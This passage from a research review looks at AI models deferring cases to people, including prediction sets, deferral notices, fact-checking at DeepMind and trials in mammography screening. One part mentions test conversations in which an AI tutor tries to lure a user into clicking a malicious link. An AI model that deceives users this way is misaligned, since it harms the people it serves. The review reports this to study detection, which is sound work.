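| Hard, distorted, shorter lists | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted, longer lists | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy images, people did worse with conformal lists than with the other two displays, often choosing another label even though the top one was always right. The other displays also showed the model's probabilities, which may account for some of the difference. On hard, distorted images, people did better with conformal lists than with either of the other displays, whether the lists were shorter or longer. List length mattered more on hard, undistorted images, where accuracy was 74.2% with lists of about eight labels but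 52.8% with lists of about 51.

For the distorted images in the last two rows, people who had no help were right on 23.6% of those with shorter lists and 52.2% of those with longer lists. A list of 30 labels nearly doubled accuracy, while a list of 91 did not improve it. In both rows, people who saw the model's top label were less accurate than people who had no help, because the model was almost always wrong and some people believed it.

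The guarantee no longer applied to the distorted images, but the lists grew longer and still contained the true label for 90% of these hard images. People chose it only about half the time. On undistorted hard images, too, when people with conformal lists answered wrongly, the right answer was on the list 60% of the time.

Over all 16 images, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal lists. The model alone would have been right on about 58% of the images that participants saw, so people with any kind of help did better than the model. But half of the images were deliberately hard, and on an ordinary sample the model was right 82.5% of the time. Conformal lists improved accuracy by only three points over a single label, and they also need labelled images for calibration. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those images might sometimes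 be better used to train the classifier.

### One list, several reasonable answers

Some of these mixed results may come from the lists themselves, because it is unclear how a sensible person should use one. Hullman and colleagues compare lists with calibrated probabilities, which let a radiologist who knows no more than the model and wants the fewest errors choose the most probable label. A list doesn't show which of its labels is most likely.

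Suppose that half of all films show pneumonia, a third show fluid and a sixth show a mass. The error level is 5%, and the list for one film contains fluid and mass. Radiologists could reason in at least three ways:

- One divides the 95% in proportion to how common the two conditions are. This gives 63% for fluid and 32% for a mass, with 5% left for pneumonia, so the answer is fluid.
- Another treats everything on the list as equally likely and has no reason to prefer either label.
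- A third wants to avoid the worst outcome, an undetected mass, and answers "mass".

The first radiologist misreads the guarantee, which applies to lists on average and not to this particular one. The third has some theoretical support, since other researchers have proved that choosing the action with the least bad worst case is the best strategy for a cautious person who has only the list. No single strategy is best for someone who just wants to be right as often as possible, because the best choice depends on how often each diagnosis goes with each list, which a hospital with many labels could hardly estimate.

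Side information makes the problem harder. If the radiologist knows that the patient has had lung cancer, a list of pneumonia and fluid is less likely to contain the true diagnosis than it would be for the average patient, but the screen doesn't show how much less likely. Forced choice prevents the radiologist from using that knowledge to answer "mass", while free choice allows it but leaves the radiologist to guess how much to trust the list. Hullman and colleagues point out that calibrated probabilities have a similar weakness, because they also leave out what only the person knows.

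This is a problem for prediction sets. When people know nothing that the model doesn't, Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to be more accurate, as it was on two of Cresswell's three tasks. But people are usually kept involved because they do know more, and then the guarantee no longer describes the case in front of them.

Lists may still help direct attention. A doctor with two minutes per patient can't consider every disease, and a short list shows where to look or which test to order. Clinicians in one set of interviews described using lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to decide who should stay in hospital. Neither use requires picking one label, so experiments that score only the final label would not measure this benefit.

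### Several readers, and lists for some films only

With several radiologists, the hospital can also use the list to decide whose opinions to count. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025), each expert first gives an answer, and the system drops anyone whose answer is not on the model's list. It then considers how likely each remaining expert is to be right when giving that answer, and converts this chance to odds. An 80% chance gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a 40% chance gives 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The system multiplies the odds, so it leaves out everyone at 50% or below, whose odds of 1 or less cannot raise the product. The selected experts then choose from the list, and the majority decides.

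In simulations with recorded human labels for two sets of photographs, this method did better than choosing experts at random or following the largest group. It assumes that experts make mistakes independently of one another, and it saves little labour because every radiologist has to read the film before the system can decide whom to leave out.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, combine lists with abstention. The model abstains on the films it is least confident about and gives lists only for the others, so it never has to list nearly every label. But if the hospital set the confidence threshold using only old films and then applied it to a new one, it would be treating the new film differently from the old ones, and the films would no longer be exchangeable.

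The solution is to rank the new film together with the old ones. Suppose the hospital has 99 old films and wants lists for at least 70% of cases.

1. Rank all 100 films by the model's confidence and accept the top 70.
2. If the new film is not among them, the model abstains.
3. If it is, use the 69 accepted old films to set the cut-off for the list. With an error level of 10%, the cut-off may leave out the true label on at most (69 + 1) × 0.1 − 1 = 6 of them.

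The program has to repeat this for each new film. A faster version reuses the same thresholds. Its guarantee holds with high probability, and its lists are slightly more cautious. On two standard datasets, both versions met their targets and performed almost identically. Part of the reduction in average length comes from leaving out films that would have had long lists. If 30% of films would have had five-label lists and the rest average 1.5 labels, abstaining on the first group cuts the average from 2.55 to 1.5 without shortening any list.

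The guarantee covers only the accepted films, and whoever handles the other 30% gets no list. It is unclear whether a list would have helped them. On the hard, distorted photographs that Zhang and colleagues used, people gained 21 points from lists of about 30 labels and nothing from lists of about 91.

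## Do people perform as the algorithm assumes once cases are passed to them?

A hospital estimates the radiologist's accuracy, h(x), mostly from old films that the radiologist read in the ordinary course of work. The deferral rule then assumes that the radiologist will read the same kind of film equally well when it comes from a model that has declined to label it. Deferral could change the radiologist's performance in several ways:

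- The radiologist sees only films that the model finds hard, with no easy ones in between.
- The mix of diagnoses changes, so a condition that was rare may become common, or the reverse.
- The radiologist may take the deferral itself as a hint, for instance that the film is difficult or that the model found nothing.
- The radiologist may have fewer films to read, or more that take a long time.
- Skills may improve with practice on hard films, or fade on the kinds of film that the model now keeps.

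Lower accuracy on the deferred films doesn't show that the algorithm's assumption has failed, because those films may be harder. If the radiologist is right on 96% of easy films and 75% of hard ones, and the model keeps the easy ones, the radiologist's average falls to 75% even though h(x), the chance of reading a given film correctly, stays the same. The assumption fails only if that chance depends on how the film reached the radiologist.

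In the earlier example of 1,000 films, deferring the 200 films best suited to deferral led to 22 fewer errors than using the model alone. A drop of only 11 percentage points in the radiologist's accuracy on those 200 would erase that gain.

### Telling people that the model deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested how the message shown with a deferred case affects people's judgments. They used pictures from wildlife cameras, which movement triggers and which often photograph no animal. A model filtered out the empty pictures and deferred about 1% to people. The researchers recruited 198 people online to judge 80 of the deferred pictures. Each person saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

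| | No prediction shown | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% right | about 56% |
| Note that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The right-hand figures follow from averages in the paper.) The note raised accuracy by three points on average. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took it as a sign of a hard picture and concentrated more, but they didn't record how long people spent. Contrast may also have helped, because only half of each person's pictures carried the note. A queue of only deferred cases would lack that contrast, since every case would carry the note.

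Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy overall. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the model had judged correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures it had misjudged. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, which left less room for improvement. The net loss of 1.8 points also depends on the choice of pictures. Bondi and colleagues picked a sample on which the model was right half the time, but it was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred. At that rate, the loss would shrink to about 0.7 points.

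Doctors and nurses responded less well to a similar note. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians nine case histories each of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians chose treatments for three possible causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease), which could occur in any combination. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw a model's score for every cause, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so they hid all the wrong ones and a few right ones.

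| On the causes with misleading scores | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores eliminated the extra needless treatments but not the extra omissions. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians omitted 11 more than they had without AI. The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be chance, but the rise in omissions was statistically significant. Some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although each had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The scores still shown for other causes may also have drawn their attention, which couldn't happen if a model deferred on the whole film.

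Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have added some errors later, but it wouldn't explain why only omissions rose. Omissions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had. That suggests training might help, though the experienced group also contained more physicians and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

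*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a third experiment, a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues with 196 participants. People felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on cases that a model had deferred than on cases drawn at random. They also performed better on the deferred cases whether or not they knew that an AI had chosen them, so telling them seems to have mattered little. The better performance doesn't establish that h(x) rose, because the groups worked on different cases and a good deferral rule picks the ones that suit people.

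### A different mix of cases

Models are often least sure about classes that were rare in their training data, so they defer a larger share of those cases. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on detecting collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The rarer class made up about 3% of the training films. When the methods deferred 10% of all films, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. If the test films had the same mix as the training films, that class would make up roughly 12% to 16% of the films the radiologist received.

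Deferred cases can come much more heavily from one class when that class is rare in training but common in use. Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of the more common type of galaxy from a galaxy classifier's training data. With one method, that type's share of the deferred images rose from 51% to 90%.

One study asked volunteers recruited online to each sort 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth", and analysed the answers of 226 of them. The groups differed only in the proportion of images drawn from each of two pools. Participants were not told the proportions and received no feedback.

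| Share of smooth galaxies | Right on smooth | Right on non-smooth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the overall averages.) People did worse on whichever type was more common. Studies of airport security have found the opposite, that screeners tend to miss dangerous objects because they are rare. Pesenti and colleagues think that their participants expected a fairly even mix and began to doubt themselves when the same answer kept coming up. Consistent with this, people in the group with 90% smooth galaxies answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time.

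Pesenti and colleagues also found that in the lopsided groups, a switch to a different answer was more likely to be wrong if it came after a long run of identical answers. This could happen even if long runs didn't make anyone doubt themselves. A long run usually consists of the common type, so the switch is to the rare type, which is usually the wrong answer.

The result doesn't predict harm in the X-ray example, where deferral moved the mix closer to even. It matters more when a model is given many cases of a kind that was rare in its training data. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

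### Checking facts at Google DeepMind

None of the experiments whose figures are given above used a model's answers for some cases and people's answers for the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, evaluated that arrangement on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given its users. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority vote was taken as the correct answer.

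The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model. It broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict.

Jain and colleagues then had 475 people recruited online check the sentences without AI help. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the five or six people who checked each sentence raised this to 80.6%, still below the AI's 87.7%. (An appendix gives the majority's accuracy as 84.7%.)

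To divide the sentences, the researchers compared thresholds on the AI's confidence and chose 0.62, one of a few that gave the highest combined accuracy. The AI kept every sentence for which its confidence was above the threshold.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
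| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The sentences that confused the AI were harder for people too, but people's accuracy fell much less. Using people's answers on the 280 sentences corrected a net total of about 30 errors, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

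The 89.3% figure also depends on the assumption that h(x) is fixed. People checked all 1,918 sentences, easy and hard together, and the researchers afterwards kept only their answers on the 280. A second round was closer to real deferral because people checked only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or less.

### Why showing the AI's verdict misled people

In the second round, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with sentences on which it was less accurate than they were. Ten separate groups of about 72 people each worked on the low-confidence sentences. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

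| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures.) People who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning often adopted it. This helped when the verdict was right, but the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit. People who saw only the quoted evidence had to reach their own conclusion, and the quotations could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

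Showing the AI's confidence with its verdict also made people less accurate on sentences the AI got wrong, even though its confidence on these never exceeded 62%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The verdict alone caused no statistically clear drop. Adding a confidence score or an argument seems to have made the verdict more persuasive, even when the score was low enough to call for caution. In a separate test, a bonus for accuracy didn't stop people from following wrong verdicts that came with reasoning.

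Another group saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". They didn't follow the AI when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the arguments because there was so much text.

To get enough answers for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the evidence-only version with 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combining these answers with the AI's gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set.

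This success fits a broader pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 comparisons between a human-AI combination and the better of the two alone. On average, the combination outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better alone, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Jain and colleagues created the first situation by sending people only the sentences that people judged better than the AI did.

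### Practice changes what helps

In a third round with the same pool of raters, showing evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the 280 hard sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. Showing everything, including the verdict and the confidence, reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%.

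With these practised raters, the division of labour reached 90.3% without assistance. The 264 people who produced the earlier figure of 91.3% could include anyone from the previous rounds, so some of the rise from 89.3% probably came from practice rather than from the evidence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Practice may not explain all of the improvement either. The study compares rounds rather than tracking individuals, so weaker raters may have dropped out. Some people may also have seen sentences they had already checked. Whatever the cause, a rejector that relied on the first round's results would have underestimated how well people performed in the third. In this study the error would have made little difference, because the best threshold hardly changed.

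### The same approach on other tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to extend the DeepMind result beyond fact-checking. Rishub Jain directed this project too, so it isn't an independent replication. The questions came from nine sources and included graduate-level science, long stories, logic puzzles, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The researchers dropped one source because the AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was right on 98.3% of its questions. They set the thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and measured the results on the other 952, which avoids the weakness in how the DeepMind study chose its threshold.

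GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer of the human participants was right on 49.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between them reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rejector could not have exceeded about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor indicator of which questions those were. On the conversations about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

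Dividing the work improved accuracy on factual questions in both studies. In Xu and colleagues' study, it raised accuracy on those that required a web search from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as at DeepMind, though this amounts to three questions out of 180. At DeepMind, the AI's low confidence had picked out sentences that people judged better than the AI, but in Xu and colleagues' study it mostly picked out questions that were hard for everyone. They selected the questions on which the AI was least confident within each source, and 122 of these were in the test set. Individuals working alone answered 28.4% of them correctly, and the AI answered 37.7%.

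Another group saw the AI's two most likely answers to these questions, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy was 38.3%, slightly above the AI's. They scored 60.9% where the AI was right, compared with 43.5% for people without help. Where the AI was wrong, they scored 24.6% compared with 19.3%, a difference that could be chance. People adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance. But it isn't over-reliance by the DeepMind study's definition, because people did no worse on the AI's errors than people without help. Xu and colleagues didn't test showing evidence alone, the most successful display in the DeepMind study, so we can't tell from their results whether it would work on other tasks.

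They also tried having the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass on only the parts it was unsure about. On the 20 low-confidence search questions, this raised the human majority's accuracy from 45% to 55%. On the 17 about deception, splitting produced no correct answers. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The AI doing the splitting produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

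The participants were members of the public, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's errors in science. GPT-5-mini is also a small model from 2025. The results are therefore weak evidence of how specialists would do alongside the strongest models of late 2026.

### Which changes researchers have measured

| Possible change in h(x) | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People know that the model deferred | Measured: higher accuracy on wildlife pictures, more omitted treatments among clinicians |
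| The mix of cases shifts | Measured with members of the public and galaxy images |
| Skills improve with practice | Measured between rounds of fact-checking, but not in the same individuals |
| People see only hard cases | Not measured separately from the other changes |
| Workload changes | Simulated |
| Skills fade through disuse | Supposed |

To isolate the effect of seeing only hard cases, researchers would have to give people the same hard cases both alone and mixed with easy ones. Measuring the effects of disuse would require following people for months after a model had taken over their routine cases, but the sessions in these experiments lasted a few hours at most.

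Dang and colleagues say workload and fatigue might make an expert's accuracy vary, but their experiments simulate this variation. In the most difficult setting, an expert can drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing. The experiments test whether an algorithm can follow such changes, but they don't test whether real workloads cause them.

If workload affects accuracy, updating the estimate of h(x) would not be enough, because the deferral rule assumes that the decision on one film has no effect on any other. In the 1,000-film example, if the radiologist reads only the 200 films of kinds C and D, the expected total is 95 errors. Deferring the 100 films of kind A as well should prevent five errors, since the radiologist is right on 60% of them and the model on 55%. But suppose the longer list makes the radiologist two percentage points less accurate on all 300 films. That adds six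 errors, for a total of 96. The rule would still defer the kind A films, because the radiologist remains more accurate on them than the model, at 58% against 55%, even though the hospital would make fewer errors if the model handled them.

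## What has happened when machines allocated cases in medicine, fraud detection and other work?

Much of the evidence on deferral in medicine comes from replays, in which researchers take cases that doctors have already judged, let a model decide some of them, and use the doctors' recorded judgments for the rest. A replay can cover many thousands of patients at little cost, but it assumes that the doctors would have given the same answers if a model had passed them the cases. Studies of systems in use show what people do, but staff often choose when to use the AI, which makes the results hard to interpret. Randomised trials avoid that problem because chance determines which patients get which arrangement.

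The largest studies are of breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), yet they find cancer in only about six women per 1,000. A model that could safely do some of this reading would save radiologists a lot of work.

### Replaying old mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, ran their model on past scans from the German screening programme. The model scored each scan from 0 to 1 for signs of cancer, and they set two thresholds. Scans below the lower threshold counted as normal and scans above the upper one as suspicious, with no human judgment. They used the original radiologist's decision for the scans in between.

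They chose the thresholds on one set of scans and tested them on others, including 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans the model correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
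| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Split, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Split, set for fewer readings | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Split, set for more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model was worse than the radiologist overall but better on the scans where it was confident, so the main way of splitting scans between them did better than either alone. For 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, this split would flag one or two more cancers than a single radiologist and raise about 100 fewer false alarms.

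However, the screening programme had already found those extra cancers. The data contained only cancers that screening had detected, so when one radiologist had missed a cancer, the other had caught it. The replay therefore can't show whether the model would find cancers that both radiologists miss.

There is less risk here that deferral will change radiologists' performance by changing the mix of diagnoses they see, because the model removes clear cancers as well as clear normal scans. Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common among the referred scans as in the whole population.

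### How CoDoC learns where to defer

Searching for the best thresholds works less well when there are few cancers to learn from, because many different thresholds then give the same result on the old cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) presents CoDoC, a method for choosing among those thresholds, developed largely at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC works with a finished diagnostic model that the hospital cannot modify. For each old case, it needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the result of a biopsy or laboratory test.

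1. Divide the old cases into four groups: cancers that the clinician flagged, cancers the clinician cleared, healthy people the clinician flagged and healthy people the clinician cleared.
2. For each group, draw a smooth curve of how common each model score is.
3. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, which leaves 1 − λ for specificity.
4. At each score, calculate whether handing the case to the clinician would raise the weighted total. Defer at the scores where it would.

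Suppose the model's own answer at some score is "no cancer". Deferring can change the outcome only if the clinician flags the case, so the gain from deferring is

λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and were flagged) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy people who have this score and were flagged).

Suppose the old cases include 200 cancers and 10,000 healthy people, and λ is 0.5. Among cases with scores near 0.4, the clinician flagged six cancers (3% of all cancers) and 100 healthy people (1%). The gain is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point, so CoDoC defers. Among cases with scores near 0.1, the clinician flagged one cancer (0.5%) and 200 healthy people (2%). The gain is −0.75 points, so CoDoC keeps the model's answer. Because λ weights percentages rather than numbers of people, finding one more cancer here counts as much as 50 false alarms when λ is 0.5.

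The smoothing in step 2 distinguishes CoDoC from a plain search for thresholds. The two gave nearly identical results when data was plentiful, but CoDoC did better on an American dataset with few cancers.

The main test of CoDoC used existing mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. CoDoC left some cases to the AI and deferred the rest to the usual double reading, in which a third reader may settle disagreements.

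| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set for more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

These sensitivities are lower than the German ones partly because the British data include cancers that screening had missed. That makes the British data a better test, because the AI is scored as correct when it finds a cancer that both readers overlooked.

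Dvijotham and colleagues describe the version set to find more cancers as better on sensitivity and no worse on specificity, but their definition of "no worse" allows a drop of up to five percentage points. Specificity fell by one point, which would mean about 250 more false alarms among these women and about 14 more cancers found. The version set for fewer false alarms improved both sensitivity and specificity. In their summary, they report 25% fewer false alarms with equal cancer detection, though the specificities in their table imply a reduction of about 20%. The number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

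On the American dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half the readings. The sensitivity figure is uncertain because only about 30 women in the test had cancer.

CoDoC was less useful for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues paired radiologists with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays from Bangladesh. Deferral reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of the programs but did not help the two strongest. To test whether a better rule could have helped, they trained a more flexible version of CoDoC on the test cases themselves, which is normally not allowed. Even then it could barely improve on the two programs. A rule that uses only the model's score must treat all X-rays with the same score alike, so it cannot pick out the ones the radiologist would read better.

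CoDoC's results also come from replaying past cases. Google DeepMind (2023) said the test took place in a "hypothetical medical setting", and the researchers called for prospective studies.

### When German radiologists used the system

Clinics have since used a modified form of the German approach. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. The software came from Vara, which had also funded the replay, and Vara employees worked on both studies.

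Here radiologists read every scan and decided every case, including the more than half of scans that the AI tagged as "normal". If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the program displayed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again.

The replay had assumed that radiologists would accept every such alert. In practice they saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody can know how many cancers were among the rejected alerts until later screening rounds.

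Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the AI had tagged as normal in the group screened with its help. If the AI had cleared those scans alone, the women with these cancers would have received a normal result. The true number of cancers may be higher, because the tag could have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert.

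Comparing women screened with and without AI is harder, because radiologists chose when to use it. Some opened the AI viewer for scans tagged as normal and switched to their old software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's tag and the pair of radiologists who read each scan.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
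| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancers found and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Several checks supported the adjustment, including one in which a pretend intervention correctly showed almost no effect. But the favourable conclusion depends heavily on a statistical model that the researchers had to adopt after discovering how radiologists were using the software. More than half of the additional cancers were at a very early, non-invasive stage, and some of those might never have caused harm.

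To estimate the effect of real deferral, the researchers used another replay, recalculating the results as if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would have stayed 16.7% higher than without AI.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

In the German study, staff decided which scans to read with AI. If a system uses a fixed threshold instead, researchers can measure the effect of deferral without a randomised trial. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) adapt regression discontinuity, a method from economics and medicine, for this purpose.

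Suppose the rejector at the hospital scores each film by how much the radiologist is likely to improve on the model, and defers films that score 0.60 or more. Films that score 0.59 and 0.61 are much alike, but the model labels the first and the radiologist labels the second. If the radiologist is right on 90% of the films just above the threshold and the model is right on 84% of those just below, deferral raises accuracy by about six percentage points for films near the threshold. In practice, researchers fit a line to the results on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at 0.60.

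This jump also shows whether the threshold is in the right place. If the jump is six points, the radiologist is still better on borderline films, and the hospital should defer more of them if the radiologist has time. If the jump is negative, the hospital is deferring too many films. With no fee and no limit on human time, the jump is zero at the best threshold, because h(x) equals m(x) there.

When the hospital can also run the model on the deferred films, it doesn't need this method, because it can compare the two sets of labels directly and measure the effect on all the deferred films. In the earlier example of 1,000 films, deferring the best 200 raised accuracy on those films by 11 points, but raised the system's overall accuracy by only 2.2 points because the other 800 films were unaffected. Palomba and colleagues point out that researchers normally report only the system's overall accuracy,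 which hides how much deferral helps on the deferred cases.

One study tested seven deferral methods on one artificial dataset and four real ones. When the model answered 80% of the chest X-ray cases, deferring the other 20% to a human raised accuracy on those cases by about 21 percentage points. On galaxy images, where the model was better than the human, the study found no reliable benefit from deferral.

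They tested the threshold method on the artificial data, where the system was most accurate at 40% to 50% coverage. As it should be, the jump was close to zero in that range, strongly negative at 20% coverage and strongly positive at 60%. On the real datasets, most of the jumps were too uncertain to interpret because only a small share of cases lie near any threshold. With accuracies of 84% and 90%, the hospital would need roughly 240 borderline films on each side of the threshold to distinguish a six-point jump from chance.

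The method can't measure the effect on films far from the threshold, which may be the ones that deferral helps most. It also assumes that only the decision-maker changes abruptly at the threshold. Researchers can sometimes find evidence against that assumption but can never confirm it. And if deferring one film tires the radiologist and affects the reading of another, the jump at the threshold doesn't measure the full effect.

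Deployed in a hospital, the method would at least use labels that the radiologist gave after a real deferral. The published tests used existing datasets, so they show that the calculation works but not how radiologists behave when a model defers to them.

### When AI clears scans alone

A Spanish trial, published by Elías-Cabot and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, came closer to true deferral. Under the AI strategy, the AI labelled low-risk scans as normal without any radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read each of the other scans with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains that the trial was paired, meaning that the same women's scans also went through standard reading. This gave the standard readers a chance to find cancers that the AI had wrongly cleared.

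The two strategies together found 252 cancers:

| Found by | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Both strategies | 174 |
| The AI strategy only | 54 |
| Standard reading only | 24 |

The AI had labelled 11 of the last 24 as low risk, so no radiologist would have seen them under the AI strategy. Radiologists using that strategy missed the other 13.

According to the trial's abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, the AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the trial's test of being no worse than standard reading on recalls. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For every additional cancer found, about six more healthy women had to return for tests.

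The German recalculation had predicted a 15% drop in recalls if AI cleared scans on its own, but the Spanish trial found a rise of about the same size. The comparison is not exact, because the countries used different software and the Spanish radiologists had AI support on the scans they read. The Spanish trial's increases in detection and recalls came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, both rates stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%.

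The paired design does not detect cancers that both strategies missed. The 252 therefore exclude them, and the number of cancers that the AI wrongly cleared is a minimum until the women have been followed for longer.

Researchers have also studied programs that clear chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review from January 2026, found that these programs cleared 42.3% of X-rays on average, and 54.8% in a study of more than half a million real cases. They flagged 97.8% of abnormal X-rays. If 300 of a hospital's 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, a program with that rate would wrongly clear about seven.

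### A randomised trial of radiologists' time

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) has the strongest study design. Its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

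In the study described in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

In MASAI, the AI score set how many radiologists read each scan, but at least one radiologist read every scan and the AI never gave the final answer. The trial therefore tested a way of allocating human effort rather than deferral.

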